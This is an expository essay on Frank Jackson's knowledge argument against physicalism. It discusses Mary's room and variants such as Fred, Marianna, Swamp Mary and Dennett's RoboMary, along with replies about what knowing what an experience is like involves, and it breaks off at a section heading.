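# Knowing About Colour and Seeing It: The Knowledge Argument and What Experience Teaches

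## The scientist who has never seen colour

In the philosophy of mind, the knowledge argument challenges physicalism, the view that everything that exists, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. It imagines a scientist called Mary, who knows everything physical about colour vision but has only ever seen black, white and grey. One day she sees something red. If she learns something new, then her complete physical knowledge left something out, and physicalism looks false. Frank Jackson named the argument and gave it its standard form in 1982. Most philosophers reject it, as Jackson himself later did, but Gertler (2005) observes in *The Knowledge Argument* that the physicalists who reject it agree very little about where it goes wrong.

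Mary seems to be missing the phenomenal character of seeing red, which is what the experience is like for the person who has it. Philosophers use the word "quale" (plural "qualia") for a particular instance of phenomenal character, such as the look of red or the hurtfulness of a pain. They use the phrase "knowing what it is like" for the knowledge of an experience that people ordinarily get by having it.

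Jackson believed in qualia before he had the knowledge argument. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, thought it obvious that no physical description captures the smell of a rose, and he considered this a good refutation of physicalism. But he saw that it wouldn't persuade physicalists, because they didn't find the premise obvious, so he looked for premises they would accept.

### Mary and Fred

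Mary lives in a black and white room, where she studies the neurophysiology of vision through a black and white television monitor. Jackson supposes that she acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this leads, through the central nervous system, to the contraction of the vocal cords and the push of air from the lungs that produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson argues that she can learn all this without colour pictures, since otherwise the Open University (a British university that taught by television) would have to broadcast in colour. Then Mary leaves the room, or someone gives her a colour television. Jackson thinks it obvious that she will learn something about the world and about people's visual experience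 of it.

In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) extended Mary's knowledge to everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and to all the causal and relational facts that follow from it. These include functional roles (what causes a state and what it causes in turn). "Physical" therefore has a very broad meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* includes even the results of psychological experiments on perception, provided they can be stated without words for what experiences are like. A physicalist therefore cannot object that Mary learned about atoms but missed the level of description at which minds appear.

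The details of the story matter much less. In a later retelling, *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson has Mary painted white all over and dressed in black, so that she can't see the colour of her own hands. Readers who still find the room implausible can instead imagine, as Crane does in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, that Mary is blind, reads her physics in braille and then gains her sight. The example could just as well use hearing, smell or taste instead of sight.

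The 1982 paper opens with a different character, Fred, who has better colour vision than anyone on record. When he is shown a batch of ripe tomatoes, he sorts them into two groups, and when they are shuffled out of his sight, he sorts them into the same two groups again. He explains that the groups have two different colours, which he calls red1 and red2. To Fred these differ as much as yellow and blue do to everyone else, and he uses the word "red" only to fit in with other people's poorer vocabulary. Physiologists confirm that his visual system separates two groups of wavelengths at the red end of the spectrum as sharply as an ordinary one separates yellow from blue.

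Jackson supposes that the investigators know everything physical about Fred's body, brain, behaviour and history, but still cannot say what his extra colours are like. Now suppose that Fred leaves his body to science and surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else. People would be excited because they would expect to find out at last what Fred had been trying to tell them. They would not expect this if the physical information had already included it.

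Jackson called Fred a rhetorical device and moved on to Mary, whose case makes the same point with a normal observer and familiar colours. Fred's case has one advantage, which is that readers really don't know what his extra colour looks like, whereas in Mary's case they have to imagine not knowing what red looks like.

### What Mary's ignorance amounts to

A physicalist can agree that something new happens to Mary when she sees a tomato. She has a new kind of experience, her brain enters new states, and there are now facts about her that did not exist the day before. Jackson accepts all this but says it is beside the point. The problem for physicalism is what she learns about *other people*. Throughout the years she studied these people, tomatoes looked a certain way to them, and on her release she realises that she had missed this fact despite her complete physical knowledge.

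Jackson's argument also does not depend on whether Mary could imagine red. Perhaps she could, with great effort. He claims only that she would not *know* what seeing red is like, whereas if physicalism were true she would already know and would have no need to imagine it. Gertler points out that the argument would survive even if Mary experienced red inside the room, for instance from a hallucinogen. It requires only that she could not tell from her physical knowledge that *this* is the experience people have when they see ripe tomatoes, and not the one they have when they see something green.

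Jackson also makes Mary as good a logician as anyone likes, so a physicalist can't reply that she merely failed to put together things she already knew. He thinks that when she sees red, she will not say she could have worked out what it is like with a little more reasoning. This is the non-deducibility claim, that some truths about what experience is like cannot be worked out from the complete physical truth by reasoning alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* distinguishes it from the claim that Mary knows everything physical and the claim that she learns something. The distinction is useful because a philosopher can accept that she learns something and still hold that a better reasoner would have worked it out before seeing red.

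### An archangel, a Martian and a bat

The basic idea is older than Mary. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) asked what one could deduce about chemical compounds if chemistry were wholly mechanistic, so that every compound's behaviour followed from the arrangement of its particles and a few general laws. To set aside practical difficulties, he imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see atoms. The archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that ammonia is a gas that dissolves readily in water. But he could not deduce what it smells like. At most, he could predict changes in the mucous membrane and olfactory nerves of someone who sniffed it.

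Broad concluded that mechanism could not be the whole truth about the material world. He thought the laws that connect particles with smells and colours must be extra laws, which we can discover only by encountering instances. But he allowed that the archangel might know about the smell if "someone told him so". Jackson could hardly make the same exception for Mary, because she has studied everything people say about colours.

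Thirty years later the philosopher Herbert Feigl discussed similar cases but saw no threat to physicalism in them. Feigl (1967), in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, an essay first published in 1958, describes a Martian without compassion or piety who watches human beings commemorate an armistice. The Martian can predict everything they will do and say, but he lacks direct acquaintance with what they feel. Feigl also imagines that all human beings have been blind from the beginning and one day gain sight. Scientists among the blind could in principle have predicted all the brain processes and all the talk about colours that would follow, but they could not have had the experiences, imagined them or named them correctly. His reason for seeing no threat was that what one person knows by acquaintance may be the very thing that another knows by description.

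Mary's case improves on these cases mainly because she leaves her room. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a physicalist denies that the archangel is ignorant of the smell, the discussion can go no further. If he denies that Mary is ignorant of red, he has to explain why she seems to learn something when she leaves. The improvement is more in persuasiveness than in logic. A physicalist who thinks the archangel could work out the smell will think the same of Mary, and only has to explain why she seems to learn something.

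The best-known forerunner is Thomas Nagel's bat. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel denied that experience can be analysed in terms of functional states, since one could ascribe such states to robots that behaved like people but felt nothing. He held that creatures with quite different senses can understand the same physical facts, but that only a creature with a point of view like the bat's can understand what it is like to perceive by sonar. On his view, complete physical knowledge of the bat would therefore leave out what its experience is like. Nagel concluded that nobody at the time understood how physicalism could be true, not that it was false.

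Jackson acknowledged a large debt to this essay but distinguished his argument from it. His complaint was about a property of Fred's experience, the way it differs from seeing ordinary red. Other people would know about that property after the transplant without becoming Fred. Jackson said he was not complaining that nobody else can know what it is like to *be Fred*. Fred knows that he himself sees the new colour, and nobody else can know that in the way he does, but dualists have to accept this as much as physicalists do. Jackson also thought that Nagel had made too much of how hard it is for human beings to imagine the experience of so alien a creature, since physicalists make no claims about what humans can imagine.

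Gertler notes that some readers regard the first of these contrasts as a quirk of exposition, since one can restate Nagel's question as one about a general property, what it is like to use echolocation. That seems fair, but the two philosophers still drew different lessons. Nagel took the bat to show a limit to what anyone can understand from outside a point of view, while Jackson took Mary to show that an inventory of the world was incomplete.

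### The argument, step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Jackson's reasoning in a form that exposes the joints. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
3. There is something about human colour vision that she does not yet know.
4. So there are facts about human colour vision that she does not know.
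5. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical facts.

The last line follows logically from the second and fourth. If Mary knows every physical fact but there is some fact she doesn't know, that fact is not physical.

Jackson argued in 1986 that this is a problem for physicalists because they claim that the world is entirely physical, not just mostly physical. They must therefore hold that complete physical knowledge is complete knowledge. If it left something out, the actual world would differ from a physically identical world in which complete physical knowledge does cover everything. Since the two worlds agree in everything physical, the difference must lie in something non-physical that the actual world contains.

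As Gertler says, the conclusion supports a dualism of properties, on which a brain state might have both physical properties and a further, non-physical one. It does not require a soul. Jackson went on to argue in 1982 that these non-physical properties, or qualia, may be epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effect on anything physical. He considered the objection that evolution would not have produced properties that do nothing, and replied that a polar bear's coat is heavy only because a warm coat has to be. The weight does not help the bear, but it comes with warmth, which does. Qualia might come with useful brain processes in the same way.

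### A missing kind of knowledge or a missing kind of fact

The third step is that there is "something" Mary does not know, which could be any of the three kinds of knowledge that philosophers usually distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives examples of each. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy. Knowledge-how is knowledge of how to do something, such as play the piano, and on some views it is simply an ability. Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing or quality, as opposed to knowledge of truths about it, and people know their mothers in this way. Someone could read every book about a woman without ever having met her, or master the theory of the piano without being able to play a scale, but it would be odd to conclude in either case that the books had left out a fact. Crane therefore adds a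 premise to his version of the argument, that what Mary learns is a fact, because without it the argument could shift unnoticed from one kind of knowledge to another.

Even if what Mary gains is propositional knowledge, two conclusions are possible. The weaker is that she lacked a *kind of knowledge* about colour vision that the physical sciences do not supply, which leaves the world as the physicalist describes it. The stronger is that she lacked a *kind of fact*, and so that the world contains something non-physical. Jackson's talk of "information" in 1982 could be read either way, but he plainly wanted the stronger conclusion.

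The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a confused man called John to show that the weaker claim does not entail the stronger. John is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John, and if asked where he is, he will say Venice. He certainly lacks some knowledge, yet it is hard to find a fact about anyone's whereabouts that he doesn't know. When his memory returns and he thinks "I am in Amsterdam", many philosophers would say that he has come to know in a new way a fact he already knew.

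John's case is a counterexample to the general rule that whoever gains new knowledge must learn a new fact, but it does not show that Mary's case is like his. John's missing knowledge is about himself, and Jackson had set this sort of knowledge aside when he distinguished Fred's special colour from the fact that it is Fred who sees it. A defender of the argument can say that Mary's discovery is about how tomatoes look to other people, so John's case is no model for hers. But the defender now has to argue for the step from new knowledge to new facts, which he could previously take for granted.

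The main replies to Jackson part company with him at different places:

- Daniel Dennett and others reject the claim that there is anything left for Mary to learn, on the ground that someone who really had complete physical knowledge would already know what red looks like.
- A smaller group rejects the step from complete physical knowledge to knowledge of all the physical facts, because some physical facts may be of a sort that no lecture or textbook can convey.
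- Defenders of the ability hypothesis reject the claim that Mary lacks any propositional knowledge, and hold that she gains only abilities to imagine, remember and recognise an experience.
- Defenders of the acquaintance hypothesis reject the same claim, but hold that what she gains is acquaintance with a quality, which is neither a new fact nor an ability.
- The largest group of physicalists rejects the step from something Mary does not know to a fact she does not know, and treats her as a relative of John, who learns an old fact in a new way.
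- Crane accepts every step, and rejects only the further inference from "not all facts are physical facts" to the falsity of physicalism.

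## What it takes to know what an experience is like

Most of the disagreement over Mary is about what she gains. Philosophers usually say, using Nagel's phrase, that she comes to know what it is like to see red. This could mean that she knows a certain fact or that she knows a certain experience, and it isn't obvious that either kind of knowledge requires her to have seen red.

### Two readings of one phrase

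Stoljar, in *The Knowledge Argument and Two Interpretations of 'Knowing what it's like'*, explains the ambiguity with a sentence that has nothing to do with consciousness, "Alice knows where the conference is". Suppose the conference is in Rio. On what Stoljar calls the "interrogative" reading, Alice knows the answer to the question "Where is the conference?", which she could know without ever having been to Brazil. On the "free relative" reading, she knows the place where the conference is, Rio. Other verbs are less ambiguous than "know". If Alice wonders where the conference is, she wants an answer, because "wonder" can't take a place as its object. If she loves where the conference is, she most likely loves Rio.

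"Mary knows what it is like to see red" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that she has propositional knowledge of some fact that answers the question "What is it like to see red?" Or it may mean that she knows a type of experience, the one people have when they see something red, and the grammar doesn't require this to be knowledge of any fact.

A physicalist could try to answer Jackson by distinguishing two readings of the claim that Mary does not know what it is like to see red before her release. On the first reading, she does not know the experience. But someone can know a great many facts about Rio and still not know Rio, so her ignorance need not be ignorance of a fact. On the second reading, she cannot answer the question "What is it like to see red?" But she already knows some answers, such as that seeing red is more like seeing grey than like playing the piano. On this view,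 Jackson's argument fails on both readings and seems convincing only because people confuse them.

Stoljar develops this reply to give it a fair hearing, but concludes that it fails. One difficulty is how many answers Mary has to know. Someone who knows one shop in New York that sells Italian newspapers knows where to buy one, but someone who knows only that *Revolver* is good does not know which Beatles albums are good. If knowing what an experience is like resembles the albums case, Mary lacks that knowledge as long as she is missing even one answer. A defender of Jackson can also drop the disputed phrase and claim only that some fact answers the question and that Mary does not know it, and the ambiguity of "know" does not undermine that claim.

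This seems right, but anyone who uses the repaired argument has to assert that Mary lacks a fact, which the original story was supposed to make readers notice for themselves. Grammar probably cannot settle whether she lacks one. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* criticises the consensus that Mary gains propositional knowledge, and rejects the attempt to establish it from the meaning of sentences about what things are like.

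### Two conditions that pull apart

Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, treats this knowledge as interesting in its own right, and his examples include grieving, eating durian and riding a bike. He starts from two claims about what it requires:

- **The experience condition:** a person knows what it is like to do something only if that person has had the experience of doing it.
- **The answer condition:** a person knows what it is like to do something only if that person knows an answer to the question "What is it like to do it?"

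The experience condition is familiar outside philosophy, and Cath finds it in a Smokey Robinson song. The answer condition rests on the similarity between knowing what something is like and knowing where, when or why. Someone who knows why Bill left the party knows, of some reason, that it was Bill's reason for leaving. Cath takes a matching analysis of "what it is like" from other work by Stoljar. Someone who knows what it is like to ride a bike knows, of some way of being affected, that riding a bike affects a person in that way. The person affected is usually the rider but doesn't have to be. Cath has never ridden a bike, but he finds it nerve-wracking when his son rides one, and he can tell people what that is like.

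The two conditions are consistent, but they suggest opposite accounts of the knowledge. If it is knowledge of an answer, it should be like other propositional knowledge, which people can have about things they have never experienced and can usually pass on by telling one another. Cath, for example, can know that houses are overpriced without ever having owned one. But if only people who have had the experience can have the knowledge, it looks much more like an ability or acquaintance. A theory that explains one condition therefore tends to make the other hard to explain.

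Stoljar's distinction suggests a way to keep both conditions. Perhaps the answer condition applies to knowing an answer, and the experience condition applies only to knowing the experience itself. Cath thinks this underestimates what happens to Mary. When she sees a tomato, she might well say that she had always wondered what it is like to see red, and now she knows. People wonder about questions, so what she now knows must be an answer, and she apparently needed the experience to know it.

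Other cases show that knowing an answer is not enough. The philosopher Michael Tye imagines that Mary, still in her room, has a "cerebroscope", a device that shows her the exact brain state of someone who is seeing red. If physicalism is true and being in this state just is what it is like to see red, Mary can point at the screen and think, correctly, "That is how it feels to see red". She knows a true answer, but few people would say that she knows what it is like. In Cath's more ordinary example, Hannah, who has never been on a bike, watches a cyclist go past and thinks "That is how it feels to ride a bike", meaning whatever the cyclist is feeling. She is also right, but she doesn't seem to know what riding a bike is like.

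So it must matter how a person knows the answer. Tye proposes that Mary has to think of the experience using a concept that she formed by attending to her own experience of red. This is a phenomenal concept in the usual sense, and it makes the experience condition true by building it into the account.

### Marianna and the colour of the sky

Mary makes two discoveries at once when she is released, so it is hard to see what the experience itself contributes. She sees a new colour, and since she knows she is looking at a tomato, she also finds out that this is how tomatoes look to other people. In *What Mary Couldn't Know*, Nida-Rümelin (1995) invented another character, Marianna, to separate the two discoveries.

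Marianna has also spent her whole life in a black and white house, and she does not even dream in colour. She agrees to stay indoors for a psychological experiment. The experimenters fill the house with walls, tables and other artificial objects of every colour, but don't teach her the colours' names. They also keep her from seeing anything whose colour she already knows by name, such as ripe tomatoes, leaves, the sky or photographs of landscapes. Then they show her four slides, one red, one blue, one green and one yellow, and ask which shows the colour that people with normal sight experience when they look at the sky. She has heard how beautiful the sky is on a summer's day, and the red slide strikes her as especially beautiful, so she picks that one.

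If someone asks Marianna how the sky looks to people with normal sight, she will say blue, because she learned this years ago and hasn't changed her mind. But when she imagines the sky as she thinks they see it, she imagines it as red. Nida-Rümelin says that Marianna believes *non-phenomenally* that the sky appears blue to them and *phenomenally* that it appears red. Her non-phenomenal belief depends on her sharing a language with other people and trusting what they have told her. Her phenomenal belief uses the concept she formed when she saw the colour. She doesn't contradict herself, because she thinks the things people call "blue" look like the red slide. In ordinary life the two kinds of belief agree, so nobody needs to ask which kind a speaker means.

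Marianna therefore makes progress in two steps. In the redecorated house she becomes acquainted with the colours and forms phenomenal concepts of them. She can then ask which of *these* is the look of the sky, a question she could not have framed before. She learns the answer only when the experimenters let her out and she sees the sky. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, between the two steps she already knows, in one sense, what it is like to see blue, although she has a false belief about what other people see. For this reason Nida-Rümelin (1998), in *On Belief About Experiences*, recommends that defenders of the knowledge argument state it in terms of phenomenal belief and drop the phrase "knowing what it is like".

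Marianna's case shows that having had an experience does not guarantee having the knowledge Jackson was interested in, which is what Mary learns about other people. It also makes some physicalist replies harder to defend, because explaining how Mary acquires a new concept covers only the first step. The physicalist must still explain what she finds out when she applies the concept to others.

Marianna's remaining ignorance seems rather ordinary, however. If she could measure the light from the slides and knew something about the light from the sky, she could probably work out which slide matches the sky. A defender of Jackson will reply that she would be relying on having seen the blue slide as well as on physics, whereas Mary in her room has only the physics.

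### Knowing what red is like without having seen it

The experience condition also fails in the other direction, since some people seem to know what an experience is like without having had it. The oldest example is the missing shade of blue in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Someone who has seen the neighbouring shades can work out from them what the missing one looks like. Alter adds in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* that people who had already seen each of the American flag's three colours on its own might be able to work out from a detailed description what it is like to see the flag.

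Neither example gives much reason to think Mary could know what red is like, because she has seen no neighbouring colours. This suggests a weaker condition, that a person needs some experience of colour to know what any colour is like. But in 1966 the philosopher Peter Unger described a counterexample in which scientists build a man who is identical, down to the parts of his cells, to a man who has seen red and knows what it is like. The duplicate has never seen anything, but his brain is exactly like the original's, so he should be just as able to imagine red and to recognise it when he first sees it. It would therefore be odd to say that only the original knows what red is like.

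Swamp Mary, a character Dennett credits to Gabriel Love, illustrates the same point with Mary herself. Just before her release, a bolt of lightning rearranges her brain and, by an enormous coincidence, leaves it in the state it would have been in after she first saw a red rose. The lightning gives her only the lasting effects of having seen a rose, without making her hallucinate one.

Alter calls this kind of knowledge "unearned" but thinks it is still knowledge. He compares Swamp Mary with himself at a moment when he is neither seeing red nor imagining it. He still knows what red is like then, and she is in much the same state, so it seems reasonable to say she knows too. Jackson came to agree. In a 1998 passage that Alter quotes, Jackson says it was always a mistake to claim that nobody could know what seeing red is like without having seen it, since a false memory trace would be enough.

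One might object that knowledge needs the right sort of cause, and that a lightning strike is not one. Alter replies that the objection may not apply to people whose brains scientists have altered on purpose, and that the dispute may partly be about the word "knowledge". He is concerned instead with how similar Swamp Mary's state is to that of someone who has seen red.

Another objection is that Swamp Mary has no phenomenal concept of red, because people can form such concepts only by having the experience. Alter answers with a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers. While people attend to an experience, they can form a concept that includes the quality they are attending to, and this concept lasts only as long as the experience. Afterwards they keep a "standing" concept, whose content may depend on their disposition to recognise the quality when they meet it again. Swamp Mary lacks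 the short-lived concept, but so does everyone who isn't looking at something red. She has the disposition, so she can have the standing concept. Philosophers are free to define phenomenal concepts so that hers does not count, but they would then need another name for a concept that plays the same role.

These cases are no evidence that anyone could do without experience in practice. Alter notes Unger's suggestion that when early empiricists such as Locke and Hume seem to say that experience is necessary, they may have meant only to describe how humans happen to be.

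### Why these cases do not refute Jackson

Alter argues that even if people can know what red is like without having seen it, it does not follow that Mary could find out from her science. Jackson's argument needs only the non-deducibility claim, which is about what Mary can work out by reasoning, not about every way she might come to know.

He illustrates the difference with two ways of coming to know that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. One is to prove it from Euclid's axioms. The other is to use a device, brought by a neuroscientist from the future, that puts people's brains into the state of someone who knows the sum. The device works only if its user first thinks about Euclid's axioms for a few seconds. Both methods give people the same knowledge, and the axioms are essential to both, but only those who construct the proof have deduced anything.

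The lightning gives Swamp Mary her knowledge the same way the device does. Alter makes the same complaint about RoboMary, a robot in one of Dennett's examples who uses her physical knowledge to put herself into the state that seeing red would have caused. Alter accepts that someone could deduce the look of Hume's missing shade, but only from information about how other shades look. Mary has no such information about any colour.

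Alter also considers a subtler objection, in which Mary does the deducing. Swamp Mary's knowledge is a lasting state of her brain, there is nothing it is like to be in that state, and the lightning that produced it only rearranged matter. So the original Mary, still in her room, should be able to learn everything about this state from physics, including what Swamp Mary knows about red. Alter replies that Mary would be just as puzzled about Swamp Mary as about everyone else. For all she could tell, Swamp Mary's knowledge might be about how grass looks to other people. Even dualists usually accept that laws of nature connect experiences with brain states, so they can allow that a rearranged brain contains information nobody could deduce from physics.

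This answers the objection but provides no new evidence that Mary is ignorant. A reader who thinks she could deduce the look of red from an ordinary brain will think she could also deduce it from Swamp Mary's. The cases refute the experience condition, at least as a claim about every possible knower, but they don't make the non-deducibility claim any more or less plausible.

### Cath's solution

If Swamp Mary knows what red is like, then her knowledge depends on the state she is in, however she got there. Cath builds his account on this idea. Theories of knowledge usually focus on where a true belief came from, for example whether it rests on good evidence, and he calls knowledge in this sense "upstream". He calls knowledge "downstream" when a person holds a true belief in a way that enables them to do certain things. He takes this idea from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who observed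 that people looking for someone who knows how to fix a leak often just want the leak fixed.

The same interest affects how people talk about other kinds of knowledge. Cath describes James, who correctly believes that a certain bookshop is on Flinders Street in Melbourne but doesn't know the area and could not find the shop. Anyone lost with him would naturally say that he doesn't know where it is. Similarly, a head chef choosing a stand-in wants someone who knows what it is like to taste an oversalted dish. She needs a person who can recognise that taste, imagine what a change to the recipe would do, and remember how her own version tastes.

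On Cath's account, when people say that someone knows what it is like to have an experience, they typically mean that three things are true of that person:

1. The person truly believes, of some way of feeling, that it is a way it feels to have the experience.
2. The person holds this belief in such a way as to be able to imagine and recognise the experience itself, and normally to remember it.
3. When using these abilities, the person is able to judge that *this* is how it feels to have the experience.

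Imagining an experience itself means producing something in the mind that shares part of its phenomenal character, though it may be fainter and less exact. A person who has never tried Dutch liquorice can imagine *that* it is like other very salty things, but they normally have to taste it before they can call up the flavour. Similarly, people who have read about panic attacks may infer from their symptoms that they are having one, but this is different from recognising the feeling.

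The abilities in the second clause come from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that knowing what an experience is like is having them. Cath adds the belief and the judgement, so he can accept the answer condition in full. Hannah and the Mary who has a cerebroscope fail the second clause, because their true beliefs do not enable them to imagine or recognise anything. Marianna can imagine and recognise blue, but she makes the wrong judgement about who experiences it and when. On this account, Mary could have known the right proposition in her room and still lacked the knowledge she gains on leaving, so the account does not by itself settle whether she learns a new fact.

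Cath also expects that people can know what an experience is like by luck, which most theories of knowledge rule out. Suppose a usually reliable source tells Mary that a cupboard contains thousands of envelopes, each with a sheet of red paper inside. In fact all but one of the sheets are green, but Mary happens to pick the envelope with the red one. Her belief that this is how red looks is true only by luck. Still, she could now fetch the red tube from an unlabelled box of paints, and Cath suspects that people who wanted the paint would say she knows what it is like to see red. If so, this supports his account but makes it less clear that her knowledge is propositional in the ordinary sense.

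Remembering is not strictly necessary on this account, because nobody can really remember an experience they never had. Swamp Mary could have only apparent memories of red, but she could imagine and recognise it. Cath follows Lewis on the other abilities. Lewis called experience the best teacher but allowed that magic or future neuroscience could also provide them. Having the experience is less essential when it is complex, like going to war, because people can learn something of what it is like from similar experiences of their own. But a simple experience such as seeing red may be "atomic", meaning that it shares no parts with other experiences from which someone could imagine it. Cath therefore requires having had the experience only when it is atomic and the circumstances are normal, and he leaves open whether any experiences are atomic.

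## Whether complete science would tell Mary what red looks like

Even if nobody can put the look of red together from other experiences, someone might still be able to work it out from science. Most physicalists agree with Jackson that Mary could not and look for his mistake in a later step, but a few think she could.

These few reject the non-deducibility claim. As Alter states it, some phenomenal truths (truths about what experiences are like) cannot be "a priori deduced from the complete physical truth", that is, reached from it by reasoning alone. Jackson infers the claim from Mary's story. If she could deduce every phenomenal truth, she would have done so in her room and would learn no truths when she left. But she does learn some, so there must be at least one that she could not deduce. Jackson needs only one such truth, so his opponents have to show that she could deduce them all.

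Alter adds that the truths Mary reasons from should include who she is and what time it is. She could not learn from a physical description of the whole world which person she is, but this gap in her knowledge has nothing to do with colour.

### The blue banana

Daniel Dennett is the best-known opponent of the claim. In 1991 he gave Mary's story a different ending, which he later defended at length in *Sweet Dreams* (Dennett 2005). Mary's captors decide to let her see colours, and as a trick they first show her a bright blue banana. She immediately objects that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. Mary explains that she had already written down exactly how yellow and blue objects would affect her nervous system, so she knew what thoughts each would cause her to have. She says that seeing blue did not surprise her at all.

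Dennett argued that Jackson had not proved that Mary would learn something, since Jackson had written only that this seems obvious. Dennett did not claim to have proved that she would react as he described, and he regarded the two endings as little fantasies with equal authority. He called such stories "intuition pumps" and recommended varying their details to see whether they still produce the same reaction. He thought Mary's story produces its usual reaction only because readers imagine something easier than her knowing everything physical, such as her knowing a great deal.

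The philosopher Howard Robinson objected that knowing how one would react to blue is different from knowing what it is like to see blue. Dennett replied that nobody had yet explained the difference. He argued that if Mary could predict all her own words and reactions, she might well know already what seeing blue would be like.

But Mary could pass the banana test and still learn something. Suppose she looks at the banana and notices that her thoughts are the ones she had predicted for blue. She can then correctly conclude that it is blue, even if she had no idea until that moment what blue looks like. People who have only read about panic attacks may work out in the same way that they are having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reply of this kind, in which Mary sees the colour, forms a phenomenal concept of it, and connects that concept with what she already knew about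 wavelengths and objects. This gives her many new beliefs about experiences of that colour, so her earlier knowledge was incomplete.

Dennett says that readers who take the story this way misunderstand him. His Mary had worked out *in advance* what it would be like for her to see blue. If so, she learns nothing, but her success with the banana no longer supports Dennett's view, because a Mary who only recognised her own reactions would have done just as well.

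### A proof in 4,765 steps

Dennett imagines a traditional philosopher asking how Mary could have worked this out, and answers that she deduced it, with a proof of 4,765 steps for red and another 300 for green, after which the other colours were fairly easy. The traditionalist protests that there are no such proofs. Dennett asks how he knows, given that people once found it just as obvious that the Earth does not move.

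Dennett is entitled to ask for an argument, but he doesn't suggest what any of the 4,765 steps might be. So far, neither philosopher has given the other a reason to change his mind.

William Lycan, a philosopher who thinks that Mary does learn something, argued in correspondence with Dennett that nobody can deduce something from impersonal science if they can't put it into words, or can express it only by pointing to it. People who try to say what seeing blue is like soon run out of words and fall back on "It's like . . . *this*."

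Dennett replied that Lycan had shown only that describing red to Mary is hard. Someone who has never seen or touched a triangle can learn what to expect from a few well-chosen words, and a good novelist can convey Paris by moonlight in a few thousand. Perhaps red would take a few billion words, which Mary could read and understand as easily as other people read a sentence. To explain why experiences seem indescribable, Dennett uses the example of a Jell-O box torn in half. The torn edge is so irregular that the only practical way to detect its shape is to hold the other half against it. Nobody can describe this shape in a sentence, but only because it contains so much information.

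These examples are a poor guide to Mary's case because readers can see how the long description would work. The torn edge is a shape, so a patient person could list the position of every point along it. Readers of the novel have seen moonlight and streets, and the novelist tells them how to combine these. Mary has no colours to combine, and it is disputed whether red has a structure that could be listed like the points on the edge. If it doesn't, a longer description would not help her.

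The philosophers George Graham and Terry Horgan, whom Dennett discusses at length, brought out what the two sides disagree about by imagining that Mary has a daughter, Mary Mary. She also grows up without colour, and she accepts a theory that Michael Tye then held. On this theory, what an experience is like is entirely a matter of its content. This content is about properties that people can tell apart without having concepts for them, and it is ready to influence their beliefs and desires. Mary Mary understands the theory thoroughly, so if it is true, she has no reason to expect surprise when she sees colours. But Graham and Horgan say that she would surely be surprised and delighted, and they conclude that the theory must leave something out.

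Dennett accepts everything up to the word "surely", which he regards as a sign that an argument is missing. He agrees with Graham and Horgan that a theory like Tye's leaves Mary nothing to discover. They take this as a reason to reject the theory, but he thinks the theory is broadly right about what experiences are like and concludes that Mary Mary would not be surprised.

### RoboMary

Dennett accepts that he should say more about how Mary could work out what red looks like, and to make this easier he turns her into a robot. RoboMary is a Mark 19, a model that normally has colour vision, but her makers have given her black and white cameras and left the rest of her hardware normal. She learns everything about how Mark 19s see colour, including how they encode a million shades as numbers.

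RoboMary then writes a program to colour in what her cameras show her. When she looks at a ripe banana, the program looks up the usual colour of ripe bananas and inserts the numbers for that colour into the image. Her colour registers are the parts of her memory that hold the colour of each point in the image. She compares the numbers in them with those in other Mark 19s looking at the same things, and corrects any errors. When she gets her colour cameras, she notices no difference and has to check that they are there.

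Some readers will object that robots don't have experiences. Dennett answers that this assumes his materialism is false, since he holds that human beings are robots of a sort. A more serious objection is that RoboMary has cheated by giving herself colour experiences before the cameras arrived. The human Mary could do something similar by rubbing her closed eyes until she saw coloured patches, or by stimulating her visual cortex with magnets.

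Dennett thinks it is hard to say what should count as cheating. Suppose Mary daydreams for hours about what red might look like, finds the right answer and confirms it against everything she knows. When she then sees three coloured circles, she immediately picks out the red one. One could say that she figured out what red is like without seeing it, which would refute Jackson, or that she gave herself the experience by imagining red, which would prove him right. Dennett says that if philosophers count anything that gives Mary the knowledge as an experience of red, they have spent a lot of time on a trivial question of definition.

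To avoid this problem, he describes a second robot, Locked RoboMary, who can neither see nor imagine colours. Her story goes like this:

1. Her makers restrict her colour registers to shades of grey. The code uses numbers below a thousand for greys, and the lock filters out colour values, whether they come from seeing or from imagining. She cannot break the lock.
2. She looks at a ripe tomato, and her registers fill with middling greys. She can work out the tomato's shape from its shading, and she knows from an encyclopedia that it is probably red, but she can't use this knowledge to change the registers.
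3. The grey image affects the rest of her system in hundreds or thousands of ways. Dennett calls her total response state A.
4. In some spare memory she builds a complete model of herself, just as she would model any other robot. The model has no lock. She works out how it would respond to the tomato if it saw the tomato's normal colour, and finds that it would go into state B. This is the state she would be in herself if her own registers were not locked.
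5. She notes every difference between A and B, makes all the necessary adjustments, and puts herself into B.

State B is the set of dispositions to think and react that an experience of red would normally cause in RoboMary. It is not itself an experience of red or an act of imagining red. Dennett concludes that RoboMary, once in this state, knows what it is like to see a red tomato. She has reached by hard work the condition that Swamp Mary reached by accident, when lightning struck. Nothing surprises RoboMary when her makers unlock her registers and give her colour cameras.

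### Whether RoboMary deduces anything

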